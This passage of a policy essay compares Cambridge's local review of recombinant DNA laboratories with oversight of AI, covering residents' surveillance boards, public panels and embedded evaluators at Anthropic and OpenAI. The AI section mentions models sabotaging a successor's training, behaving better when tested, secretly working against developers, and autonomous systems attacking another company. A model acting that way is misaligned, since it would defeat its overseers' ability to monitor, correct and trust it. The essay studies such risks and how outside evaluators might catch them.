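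The single approval was a real concession because a yearly public review would have let residents ask whether the rules were still good enough, while an inspector can only find whether a laboratory has broken them. Permits now last a year, but the city can refuse to renew one only for a material breach, so companies still have most of the security Biogen wanted.

The city and Biogen probably compromised, with the company accepting inspection, fees and health monitoring in exchange for predictability. Sullivan's instruction may have led the city to concede more than it needed to. If that was capture, it was weak, because Cambridge residents were still better protected than before, when the law was missing and nobody had noticed.

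### What Vellucci said in private

A month after the vote, Biogen's president, Robert Fildes, told The Christian Science Monitor that he would like NIH to relax its Guidelines and Cambridge to loosen its ordinance to match (*Cities seek tight guidelines on genetic engineering*, 1981). This shows intent to influence the rules, but Fildes made his argument in a national newspaper, where anyone could answer it.

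Mayor Vellucci's conduct was less open. In 1982 the Genetics Institute, which Mark Ptashne had co-founded, wanted a site in West Cambridge. Its chief executive, Gabriel Schmergel, recalled that at a private meeting before the vote, Vellucci said he was interested in the taxes and jobs and told him, "I'm going to roast you, but don't worry I want you here."

The story depends on Schmergel's memory, but it fits what Vellucci did next. At the opening of Biogen's pilot plant in 1983, Vellucci joked that the company's treasurer was already on the way to the city's offices with the tax payments. Wanting jobs for East Cambridge was a respectable reason to change his mind, and his constituents might well have agreed. But residents at the hearing would have thought they had a determined critic on their side, and might have left the hard questions to him.

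By May 1982, hardly any citizens were still asking questions. None came that month to contest Biogen's application to expand, and the biosafety committee's chairman called their absence "the biggest news". Biogen spilled engineered bacteria about two weeks later.

A company's timetable can also put pressure on reviewers. In December 1985, Repligen showed the committee slides of its new laboratory. Its business plan required the laboratory to be working by January 23, and the committee scheduled its final inspection for January 21. The timing helped Repligen, and there is no sign that the committee skipped anything. But if the inspectors had found a leak, they would have had two days to decide whether to make the company miss its deadline.

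### Platinum towns

In the early 1990s, the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, a trade association now called MassBio, offered towns a model ordinance that copied much of the Cambridge law. The model gave the local board of health the power to approve and monitor the work, in place of public hearings. In a 1990 survey, two-thirds of companies worried that local rules would be an obstacle, and they wanted a process that was "smooth" and "without harassment".

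In 2009 the association began rating towns as bronze, silver, gold or platinum. Robert Coughlin, who then ran it, told the Worcester Business Journal that "we needed cities and towns to choose to compete" and that disappointed mayors had called him about their ratings. Towns apply with a form, and the association re-rates them on a rolling basis, according to MassBio's *BioReady Communities Campaign*.

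MassBio's *Life Sciences Basics for Municipal Leaders* (2022) lists the criteria and counts 90 rated communities. A bronze town can require a special permit for a biotechnology laboratory. To reach silver, it must allow laboratories "by right", so a company whose plans fit the zoning does not need that permit. A platinum town's board of health must also have adopted the NIH Guidelines.

Scheffler writes that when MassBio began rating towns, adopting a law modelled on Cambridge's was the clearest way to earn a platinum rating. But by 2022 MassBio was advising towns that special permits, extra ordinances or "regulatory committees" would discourage companies from coming. That warning looks exaggerated, because Cambridge has a permit system and a regulatory committee and still has 130 permit holders.

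This campaign fits the definition of capture better than the Biogen negotiation does. The association clearly intended to change local rules and worked at it for decades. Higher ratings also moved towns towards what companies wanted. It is unclear whether the public lost anything. MassBio argues that experience has shown recombinant DNA work carries very low risk, and it says 95 percent of laboratories are at the two lowest containment levels. For most of them, following the NIH Guidelines is probably enough. But the Guidelines don't cover a laboratory's surroundings, and a town that no longer requires a special permit may never hold a hearing where someone could raise local conditions such as the old wooden sewers.

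Comparing towns before and after they sought a better rating would settle the question of capture. If the towns dropped a review that had been catching faults, and nobody gave a safety reason for dropping it, capture would be hard to deny.

City regulators value the ratings too. Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023), a set of slides for a public forum, lists MassBio's grades among the benefits of local regulation, along with predictability for companies and a stronger commitment to worker safety. Residents might reasonably feel uneasy when an inspector cites a grade from the industry it inspects. Still, a town must have safety rules to earn the top grade, so the grade isn't simply a reward for leaving companies alone.

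### Capture by opponents

Carpenter and Moss focus on industry, but they accept that activists or unions could also capture a regulator, since such groups may care more about safety or the environment than the public does. In Cambridge, the obvious candidate is Science for the People, because Krimsky, who sat on the 1976 board, sympathised with it.

If Science for the People captured that board, it gained little. The group wanted recombinant DNA work stopped, and the board unanimously let the work go ahead. Several of the board's rules addressed the group's complaints about workers' safety, but members could have adopted them on their merits. Krimsky's sympathies were a bias, which a board can manage if the other members know about it and can outvote the member who has it.

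There is more reason to suspect capture in the 1984 ban on chemical weapons research. Krimsky chaired the advisory committee, and some members opposed the work on moral grounds. But most members objected to the risk, and nothing in the record shows that an outside group steered the committee. The court that upheld the ban did not ask for reasons, so it probably would not have noticed such influence.

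Capture by opponents is hard to define because the people who come to a hearing are part of the public. About 200 residents gathered in Somerville in early 1981 to discuss the Genetics Institute's plan to open a laboratory there. Ptashne had offered to swallow anything the company made, but this did not reassure them. The city seemed ready to consider a complete ban, and the company abandoned the site. Those residents had a right to be heard, but neighbours who wanted the jobs or didn't much care may have stayed at home.

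In Boston, residents of Mission Hill, a working-class neighbourhood beside the hospitals, pushed hard for the city to monitor laboratory sewers and keep companies out until they fully complied with a new law. The city's medical researchers lobbied just as hard against these measures. The final rules looked much like Cambridge's, which suggests that neither side had captured the council.

### Safeguards

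Choosing members by lot protects a board from capture by whoever would otherwise appoint them. Suppose one resident in ten strongly supports one side. A random draw of nine people would include at least one of these supporters 61 percent of the time, but supporters would form a majority only about once in 1,100 draws.

That calculation assumes that everyone asked agrees to serve. If half of the strong supporters accept but only a tenth of everyone else does, supporters make up 36 percent of the people willing to serve and win a majority in about 18 percent of draws. A city that wants the benefit of a lottery therefore has to pay members properly and press reluctant people to take part.

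Fixed terms work against the slow change that Olney predicted and protect members who vote against a powerful applicant. But departing members take their knowledge with them, and Cambridge had lost so many by 1979 that its committee could barely function. Overlapping terms of about three years would be a sensible compromise, provided someone fills the empty seats.

Short terms also make members more dependent on their staff. Moss and Carpenter recommend that agencies develop their own experts, whose careers don't depend on the industry. Cambridge took a step toward this when it created a staff in 1981. But inspectors meet companies far more often than lay members do, so they may be the first to adopt the companies' outlook. The legal scholar James Kwak suggests appointing a devil's advocate inside the agency. The mock trial of 1976 served this purpose for one decision, and a permanent board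 could assign one member or consultant to argue against each important application.

Public minutes let outsiders check whether a board ever changes an applicant's plans, but only if someone reads them. They would not have recorded Vellucci's conversation with Schmergel, so members should also have to disclose private meetings with applicants and campaigners. Sam Lipson, who chairs the Cambridge committee, told Undark that once worried residents learn they can have as much information as they want, "the hunger goes away". That calms the public, but if all its critics lose interest, a committee will hear mostly from companies.

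When the council debated its first ordinance, it argued most fiercely about money. The Harvard Crimson reported that Vellucci wanted Harvard and MIT to pay for the new committee, at $11,000 to $24,000 a year, and that other councillors disagreed. A compulsory levy on everyone the committee regulates is safer than a fee paid by a client, because no payer can choose a different reviewer. The levy works best with many payers. If 130 permit holders split the cost equally and one leaves, the committee loses nothing and the others pay less than 1 percent more. In 1981 only one company and two universities could have shared the cost, so under an equal split one departure would have made the other two pay 50 percent more.

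Even with these measures, a city will still want a company's taxes. It could at least separate the officials who judge safety from those who recruit employers, and require councillors to say publicly when they accept a risk for the sake of jobs. A statewide minimum standard would go further, because towns could no longer compete by loosening their rules below it. It would also let the industry's lobbyists make their case once, in the state legislature, instead of in 351 cities and towns.

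## Effects on how and where research is done

Companies lobbied over local rules because they expected them to affect their research. A local board can delay research, drive it elsewhere, make it safer, or make the public more willing to accept it. The board deserves credit or blame only for effects that would not have happened without it. These are hard to identify in Cambridge because NIH was restricting many of the same experiments at the same time.

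### The months lost

The seven-month moratorium of 1976 and 1977 did not delay Harvard's P3 laboratory, because Harvard had not finished building it. The laboratory was due in June 1977, but that November Dahl (1977) reported in *DNA Lab Completion Postponed* that nobody could use it before the following spring, because Harvard was still renovating the rest of the building and had to revise the air exhaust. The city's biosafety committee inspected the laboratory on October 10, 1978, and approved it within eleven days. Researchers started work there on October 31, almost 21 months after the moratorium had ended, and the city accounts for at most three weeks of that time.

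By then Harvard hardly needed the $600,000 laboratory. Chira (1978), in *Cambridge Biohazards Group Inspects Recently Constructed DNA Laboratory*, reported that none of Harvard's planned experiments would require it under the rules NIH was about to adopt. Leber writes that nobody used it for P3 work. But Gil (1978), in *A Scientific Race*, found two teams working there that autumn, so it was probably used as intended for about two months.

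The moratorium did delay work at MIT, where the P3 laboratories were ready. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that the moratorium affected no ongoing project, and that none of the thirteen local laws placed an undue burden on research. The finding about ongoing projects doesn't cover experiments that people were about to start. The Office's judgment was also not fully independent, because one of its contractors for the report, Sheldon Krimsky, had sat on the Cambridge review board.

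The ordinance that followed delayed certain experiments further. David Baltimore wrote to MIT's provost to complain, "We need to be cloning now." He probably had to wait about two years or do those experiments elsewhere, because NIH did not relax its rules until the end of 1978. In *Send In The Clones*, Chira (1978) quoted a prediction that Harvard and the city would clash again if Cambridge stayed stricter than NIH. By the following spring, the city committee had lost too many members for such a clash.

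Boston University waited far longer for its level 4 laboratory. For most of the decade between the end of construction and the first level 4 work, a federal lawsuit was pending or the university was waiting for CDC approval. The city was the sole cause of delay only in the final year. Scheffler attributes several years of the delay to neighbouring communities, but Boston's laboratory rules didn't cause the residents' lawsuits, which began in 2005, a year before the city adopted the rules.

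### Two scientists who left

The moratorium disrupted Tom Maniatis's work more visibly than anyone else's. Harvard had just made him an assistant professor, and his team was about to put a copy of a rabbit gene into bacteria to multiply it. "We had everything ready, and we couldn't do anything," he recalls in the Lasker Foundation's *Following a different track*. James Watson offered the team space at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, where five people worked in a former kitchen. They cloned the gene before the end of 1976.

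Science therefore lost a few months at most. *Tom Maniatis*, a profile from his old department, Harvard MCB, suggests that the move even helped Maniatis, because teaching and administration would have kept him busy at Harvard.

Cambridge lost more when Maniatis moved to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1977. There he and his colleagues built a collection of cloned fragments covering the whole human genome. According to Harvard MCB, he was reluctant to go until he read that Cambridge had extended the moratorium. The Lasker Foundation says instead that he left because Harvard still had no containment laboratory after the moratorium ended. That problem would have arisen in any city, because NIH required the containment. Caltech had a laboratory he could use, but it had to follow the same rules, and a researcher there who forgot a pipette had to undress and sterilise everything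 again.

Maniatis returned to Harvard in the early 1980s, partly because NIH had relaxed its rules. He also co-founded the Genetics Institute (Xconomy, *Tom Maniatis, Molecular Biology Pioneer, Seeks to Help Build a Kendall Square*), so Cambridge eventually gained a company as well as the scientist.

Walter Gilbert, another Harvard molecular biologist, led a group that wanted bacteria to make human insulin. In August 1978 the group took its materials to Porton Down, Britain's germ-warfare research centre, for a single experiment. Scheffler writes that Gilbert feared delays under Cambridge's rules and arranged the visit through Biogen, which he had helped to found.

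Gilbert would have had to leave Cambridge for such an experiment even without the ordinance, which did forbid it. Stern (1995) explains in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* that NIH's rules reserved P4 for dangerous or human genetic material, and that Harvard was building only a P3 laboratory. P4 laboratories were new even in the United States, judging by a March 1978 Science News headline, *U.S. Maximum Safety DNA Lab Set to Go*. The Cambridge moratorium had ended eighteen months before the trip, although the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert* links the trip to a moratorium.

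Gilbert's team worked at Porton Down for a month, showering on the way in and out, but failed for a reason unrelated to regulation. Chira (1978), in *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked*, reported that a speck of dried rat DNA on the equipment had contaminated the human material, so the team got the code for rat insulin, which it had already cloned.

That same month Genentech, a California company, got bacteria to make human insulin. Its researchers used genes assembled from chemicals. Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin* reports that Harvard's cloned genes faced more legal restrictions. This distinction made some sense because a gene that has never been in a human cell can't carry a hidden human virus. So safety rules may have favoured one method over another, and one place over another. But Stern attributes Genentech's success largely to focus. A start-up could put everything into one product,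 while Gilbert also had students to train and broader questions to answer.

In July 1978, while still borrowing MIT's P3 laboratory, Gilbert's group in Cambridge produced bacteria that made a precursor of rat insulin.

### Where the companies went

Biogen's founders met in Geneva in 1978 and planned laboratories in several countries, so that no single city or government could stop the work. When the company looked for an American site in January 1980, an investor warned that the local committee in Cambridge would limit its work there. Biogen chose Cambridge anyway. One of its executives wrote that the battle there had already been fought, while the surrounding communities were still uncertain. The city's review took place while Biogen was planning its building, and the Office of Technology Assessment found that the review did not delay any of the company's research.

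Lipson's *The Cambridge Model* (2003) reports that Biogen officials also told the city that its established review process helped attract the company. A company has good reason to flatter its regulator, so the internal letters are better evidence. They show that Biogen valued settled rules, but less than being near Harvard or MIT.

The Genetics Institute tried to locate in two cities that had no recombinant DNA rules. In late 1980 it wanted to convert a former silversmith's works in Somerville, and in a letter to the city it blamed the early safety fears on Marxists and headline-seeking politicians. At the public meeting in January, an alderman pointed out that the scientists themselves had been frightened five years earlier, and asked, "how do you think it feels to people in Somerville?" The company gave up the site that month. Somerville's aldermen approved an ordinance in October.

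After losing its first site to public alarm in a city without rules, the company arranged to lease space from a Boston hospital beside Mission Hill. Residents there had spent years fighting a diesel power plant for the medical district, and in their flyers they asked whether DNA would be "More of the Same?" Boston passed its rules in July 1981 and the company opened its laboratory, but the site had no room for manufacturing, so the company moved to Cambridge in 1982.

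Companies in California avoided places where they expected rules. Genentech's general counsel recalled that the company chose industrial South San Francisco partly because people in Berkeley were marching and chanting "we shall not be cloned". Cetus, which was based in Berkeley, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville to avoid rules it expected. This put the laboratories under a different council's authority, but it can have done little to protect people in Berkeley from an escaped organism.

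The two regions probably differed because companies had different alternatives nearby. A company in Berkeley could find a quiet industrial town across the city line, but the towns around Cambridge were as nervous as Cambridge had been in 1976 and had not yet decided how to respond.

### Did the rules build the cluster?

Cambridge had issued fifty biotechnology licences by 2003, and about 130 companies hold permits now. Scheffler argues that local regulation helped to bring this about:

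1. A biotechnology company needs laboratories, which can cost four times as much as ordinary offices and are hard to convert to another use.
2. Venture investors wanted to pay for scientists rather than buildings, so companies needed bank loans and willing landlords.
3. Lenders feared that frightened neighbours would delay or block a project.
4. A permit under settled rules reduced that fear, so money and companies went where such rules existed.

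The first three steps are well supported. The best evidence for the fourth is that banks and landlords asked the Cambridge committee for documents showing that a company had been through the city's approval process. A 1990 report, which the industry's trade association helped commission, also found that companies trusted Cambridge not to change its rules suddenly. MIT quotes Scheffler as conceding that the idea that regulation anchors business "does not have a lot of pull" in economic theory.

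Being near Harvard and MIT explains more about why companies chose Cambridge than the city's ordinance does. The Genetics Institute's founders wanted a laboratory within fifteen minutes of Harvard by public transport. Boston and Somerville both had rules of their own by the end of 1981, so Cambridge's rules set it apart for only a few years.

Land also affected where research was done. Biogen's first site was across the street from dozens of acres that Cambridge had cleared in the 1960s for a NASA headquarters that never came. The Metropole's *David Clem* (2023) describes a developer who became the largest in biotechnology real estate east of the Mississippi by concentrating on land in Cambridge.

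The San Francisco Bay Area is the best comparison. It also had leading universities and became a centre of biotechnology, though its early companies avoided local rules when they could. A region therefore doesn't need strict city rules to attract the industry.

The rules may still have helped Cambridge at the start. Biogen arrived while the neighbouring towns were undecided, and later companies may have wanted to be near the first ones. Scheffler's evidence shows that companies preferred settled rules to an open dispute once the public was alarmed, but not that they preferred settled rules to a public that had never been alarmed.

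### From pickets to parking

Public opposition in Cambridge faded quickly. No biologist testified against Biogen at the October 1980 hearing, and the 1981 ordinance attracted little public discussion. In *Local Public Health and Biosafety in the Life Sciences sector*, a talk to health officials, Lipson (2023) said that recent disputes over laboratories in Cambridge had been entirely about housing and nuisances such as noise, light and parking. He contrasted this with the fear in outlying towns. In 2022, some opponents of a plan for laboratories at a former racetrack in Revere cited theories that Covid-19 had leaked from a laboratory.

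Some of this calm would have come without a board. By 1980 fewer scientists were worried, NIH had relaxed its rules, and many of the activists had turned to cloning and genetic screening. But people in Somerville had access to the same news, and 200 of them turned out against the Genetics Institute less than three months after the much milder Biogen hearing in neighboring Cambridge. This contrast is the best evidence that the earlier hearings in Cambridge had made a difference. The comparison is imperfect, because Biogen had offered to follow local rules while the Genetics Institute began by insulting its critics.

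When a fire alarm went off by mistake at Biogen, Cambridge firefighters would not enter the building because they were afraid of what the laboratories contained. Lipson now recommends that fire departments tour level 3 laboratories and hold drills there.

### Five gallons down a sink

The city changed what laboratories had to do. Permit applicants must explain their work to the city's committee and show it their floor plans, waste contracts and arrangements for monitoring workers' health. Some had previously described their work only to investors and other scientists. Inspectors then check details such as handwashing stations, warning signs, ventilation certificates and waste water treatment. A laboratory that moves to a higher containment level needs an amended permit.

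The rules also seem to have affected how companies built their facilities. In 1985 Repligen showed the committee a basement waste-treatment room that was "essentially a concrete bunker", with a 31-inch-high dam across the doorway. When the review board drafted the rules for manufacturing, it knew of no federal or state standard for large-scale work, so no other law would have required such a room. Repligen might have built one anyway to protect itself.

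It is harder to tell whether workers became safer. In 2003 Lipson recalled that many early start-ups in Cambridge had poor premises, small budgets and lax housekeeping, although the city had required safety training and inspections since 1977. He said conditions improved when investors paid for purpose-built laboratories and full-time safety staff. Lipson chaired the committee and had every reason to credit the ordinance, so his account is fairly strong evidence that much of the improvement came from investment.

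The training and inspections did not prevent the spill at Biogen in June 1982, when a technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The 1981 ordinance banned deliberate releases and gave companies five days to report accidental ones. City officials asked Biogen's president pointed questions, and the company had good reason to answer them because it was seeking permission to build a pilot plant. The plant opened the following year.

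The city's ordinance did not prevent the release, but it required Biogen to answer those questions. Biogen took no federal money, so without the ordinance it would have broken no recombinant DNA rule by emptying the culture into the sewer, and it might have told no one.

### No disasters anywhere

City boards can't take credit for the absence of disasters that Cambridge Day reported, because places without boards have had none either.

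A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how little the boards could have prevented. Suppose Cambridge has averaged 50 laboratories for 50 years, or 2,500 laboratory-years, similar laboratories in places without city boards have had 50,000 laboratory-years, and neither group has had a disaster. By a common statistical rule, if nothing has happened in *n* laboratory-years, the highest plausible rate is about 3/*n*, which is 3 in 50,000 for the places without boards. At that rate, the expected number of disasters in Cambridge without its boards would be 2,500 × 3/50,000 = 0.15 over the 50 years. That is the most the boards could plausibly have prevented on average, and they may have prevented none.

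Most of those other places followed NIH's rules, so this comparison measures only what a city adds to national oversight. It would not show that laboratories are safe without any oversight.

Near misses are events that could have hurt someone but didn't, and they happen often enough for researchers to count them. Permit holders in Cambridge must report bites, punctures and cuts that might have infected someone. Suppose 2 percent of laboratory workers have such an exposure each year in towns without city review, and review cuts the rate by a quarter. With 10,000 workers in each group, a researcher would expect about 200 exposures without review and 150 with it, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Lipson asserted in a 2023 talk that local rules reduce risk but gave no such figures.

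The number of accident reports could mislead, because good oversight encourages people to report. If workers in a strict town suffer ten punctures and report nine, while workers in a lax town suffer thirty and report three, the strict town will have three times as many reports despite having a third as many punctures. Researchers would need to count events that are hard to hide, such as confirmed infections, or check the reports against clinic records. NIH's draft policy would help by requiring institutions to post accident reports.

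In 2003, according to Lipson, Boston had a recombinant DNA ordinance almost identical to Cambridge's, but Boston's standing committee had lapsed. The tularaemia infections at Boston University came the next year. Three infections are too few to prove that the lapse mattered, and most laboratories in Cambridge worked with organisms that don't infect people. But if both cities kept records of exposures from those years, a researcher could compare laboratories doing similar work and estimate how much difference a functioning committee made.

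## Lay panels and outside reviewers of AI

No city appears to have asked a lay board to review frontier AI development, so AI has no record like the one from Cambridge. In some cities, boards of residents review the surveillance tools that police want to use, many of which now contain AI. Companies and governments have also asked samples of the public how AI should behave. But among outsiders, developers give specialists the most access to a frontier model before its release.

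### Residents and police cameras

The best-known surveillance board is the Privacy Advisory Commission in Oakland, California. The city created it in 2016, after residents fought a plan to link cameras and sensors across the city and its port. The mayor and councillors nominate its nine members. Under a 2018 ordinance, a city department that wants a surveillance tool has to write a report on the tool's likely effects and a policy for its use. The commission reviews both and advises the council to accept, change or reject them.

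The council decides, and it is supposed to approve a tool only if the benefits outweigh the costs and any harm to civil liberties. If the commission gives no advice within 90 days, the department can go to the council without it. Departments must report each year on how they use their tools, and residents can sue if the city breaks the ordinance.

The commission has had some influence. It supported Oakland's 2019 ban on facial recognition by city departments. It had less influence over Flock Safety's licence-plate readers, which photograph passing cars and read their plates so that police can look up where a car has been. In autumn 2025 the police wanted a new contract with Flock. Many residents feared that federal immigration agents would obtain the data, and the commission advised the council to reject the plan.

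In December, Oakland's council approved the Flock contract by seven votes to one. The contract was worth $2.25 million and covered nearly 300 cameras, according to *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), an Oakland Review of Books interview with a local reporter. The reporter had asked the police about the contract regularly since March and found in August that the city still had not signed it. Any safeguard that depended on Flock's signature was therefore not in force eight months after the vote. An advisory commission could do little about this beyond objecting.

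San Diego's city council has overruled its Privacy Advisory Board and weakened it. According to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), the city agreed a decade ago to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors, but public opposition ended the project. (PANA is a San Diego advocacy group that reposts local news reports.) The dispute led the city to set up the board. In 2023 the board advised against a police plan for new streetlight cameras and plate readers, but the council approved it. The next year the council narrowed the ordinance, which left the board with less to review.

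In June 2026 most councillors still wanted to keep Flock. Five months later they voted 7–0 to drop it, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026). A council committee had voted the same way in October, and Bowen (2026) noted in *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock* that the mayor could veto the decision. Opponents of the cameras held a press conference on the day of the final vote, and a crowd of them came to the meeting. Public pressure probably did more to change the councillors' minds than the advice they had rejected in 2023.

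Even a good policy needs someone to check that officers follow it. San Francisco tightened its rules on Flock camera data in October 2026, but Sturm (2026) reported in *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’* that similar laws already in force had failed to prevent questionable searches. Officials in Vallejo, north of Oakland, have heard concerns about how the police would store and share such data, according to Hanson (2026) in *Vallejo Police Oversight Commission mulls Flock surveillance tech*. When a city shares its data, it can discipline its own officers for a bad search but not officers elsewhere who search the same records.

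The gap in these boards' reach is much larger for frontier AI, because they review what a city's departments buy and use. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, but the city's surveillance law gives residents no say in what either company builds there, though it does give them a chance to influence the use of police cameras.

### Asking a sample of the public

Public panels on AI can include people from several countries and so represent more of the people a model might affect. In 2025 a group of companies including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere supported a deliberative poll on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran the poll using the Fishkin method, which the Texas electricity companies had used in the 1990s. About 500 people in the United States and India read briefing material, talked in small groups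 and questioned experts.

Participants were fairly comfortable with AI agents doing routine chores. They were more cautious about higher-stakes tasks, such as medical or financial ones, and wanted privacy safeguards and a way for users to stay in control. This advice was sensible, but the companies didn't have to follow it. Participants also discussed a type of product in general, so they had no particular model to approve or refuse.

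In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge how a chatbot should respond to contentious requests. It then compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI changed some passages where people disagreed with the document, and postponed or declined other changes. But participants only answered a survey, so they didn't hear one another's arguments, and OpenAI decided which disagreements mattered.

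An earlier experiment gave the public a more direct role in training. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas matched those in Anthropic's own list.

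The researchers then trained one small model on each list. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise, about people with disabilities, to the constitution of its commercial models. The public did influence those models, but only through this one principle, which Anthropic selected.

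Governments have also run panels. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, invited 60 randomly chosen people to spend three weekends discussing AI in Europe. Negotiators had already settled the main terms of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, so the panel met too late to change much in the law, though it could still influence how governments applied it.

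The sponsor writes the question, as Sullivan did in Cambridge, even when it draws the panel at random. But the Cambridge board had a particular laboratory to consider, and the work was on hold until the board reported. None of these AI panels had a comparable case to consider or a comparable hold on the work.

### Why evaluators wanted to get inside

Specialists have tested frontier models before release for several years. Outside teams have tested early versions of OpenAI's models since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, published summaries of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

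Some evaluators think such tests come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone won't reveal. And a model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested.

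The argument became stronger in 2026, when autonomous systems belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deceptive behaviour in AI, argued that testing the final version could not have revealed the problem, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees'. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise.

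### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic acted first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company equipment, desks, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

Anthropic chose METR, but it can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides whether a passage belongs in one of them. These terms are better than the previous ones, under which Anthropic could have blocked METR's review of its August report altogether. Anthropic let METR publish that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), without redactions,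 but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report and none of the wider evidence.

METR published the first results of its deeper access on November 5. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, starting two months before the announcement. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews, according to a summary on the news site Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 1,100 hours at 40 hours a week. Eight members of the Cambridge review board, which examined one kind of laboratory, would have spent a total of 800 hours if they had attended every session.

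METR studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Nobody outside the company could have made such an estimate without internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use.

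Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens with a statement that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

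That table is a clear improvement on the biosafety minutes Edward Hammond collected in 2006, because a reader at least knows what kind of evidence is missing. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the reader has to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

METR used its access to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the company's view that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It adds that those models may well have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a point that a captured reviewer would have had good reason to leave out.

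In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR could not effectively check Anthropic because it had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's staff from auditing Anthropic.

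The point about authority is right, but the evidence on independence is mixed. METR takes no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work, and in August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments, so it can risk annoying a company. Shared social circles are harder to deal with, because the field is so small that nearly everyone qualified to review Anthropic knows someone who works there.

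Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's aims match its developers' intentions, but training may have taught the models only to do well on the tests. METR's staff are far better placed than a lay panel to interpret the evidence, but they have no established answer to check their conclusions against either. NIH's advisers were in a similar position in 1976.

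### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected many of their terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
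| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training by trial and reward | The first phase covers that run only |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

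These are serious investigations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. But the investigators' access is narrower than Altman promised, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

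Transluce, a nonprofit research group, has published the conditions of its access in unusual detail. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, starting in early December, and OpenAI must approve each person. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI can refuse. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask for the removal of trade secrets and other non-public information. The rules for all four assessors also include disclosure periods, which let OpenAI ask for a delay.

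The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most worrying of these terms. Apollo's main argument for embedding evaluators was that a model can be dangerous before it is released. Transluce may find such a danger in an unreleased model and be unable to tell the public.

Access to employees matters nearly as much. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI has approved a list of employees Apollo can talk to freely. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be brought in before they discuss anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships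 over time.

The Cambridge board heard from Ruth Hubbard and George Wald, who worked at Harvard and opposed its laboratory. Neither needed the university's permission to speak. To talk to the assessors, an OpenAI researcher with similar doubts would have to be on the approved list or let the company know about the conversation. Some will decide not to talk, and the assessors may never learn what they knew.

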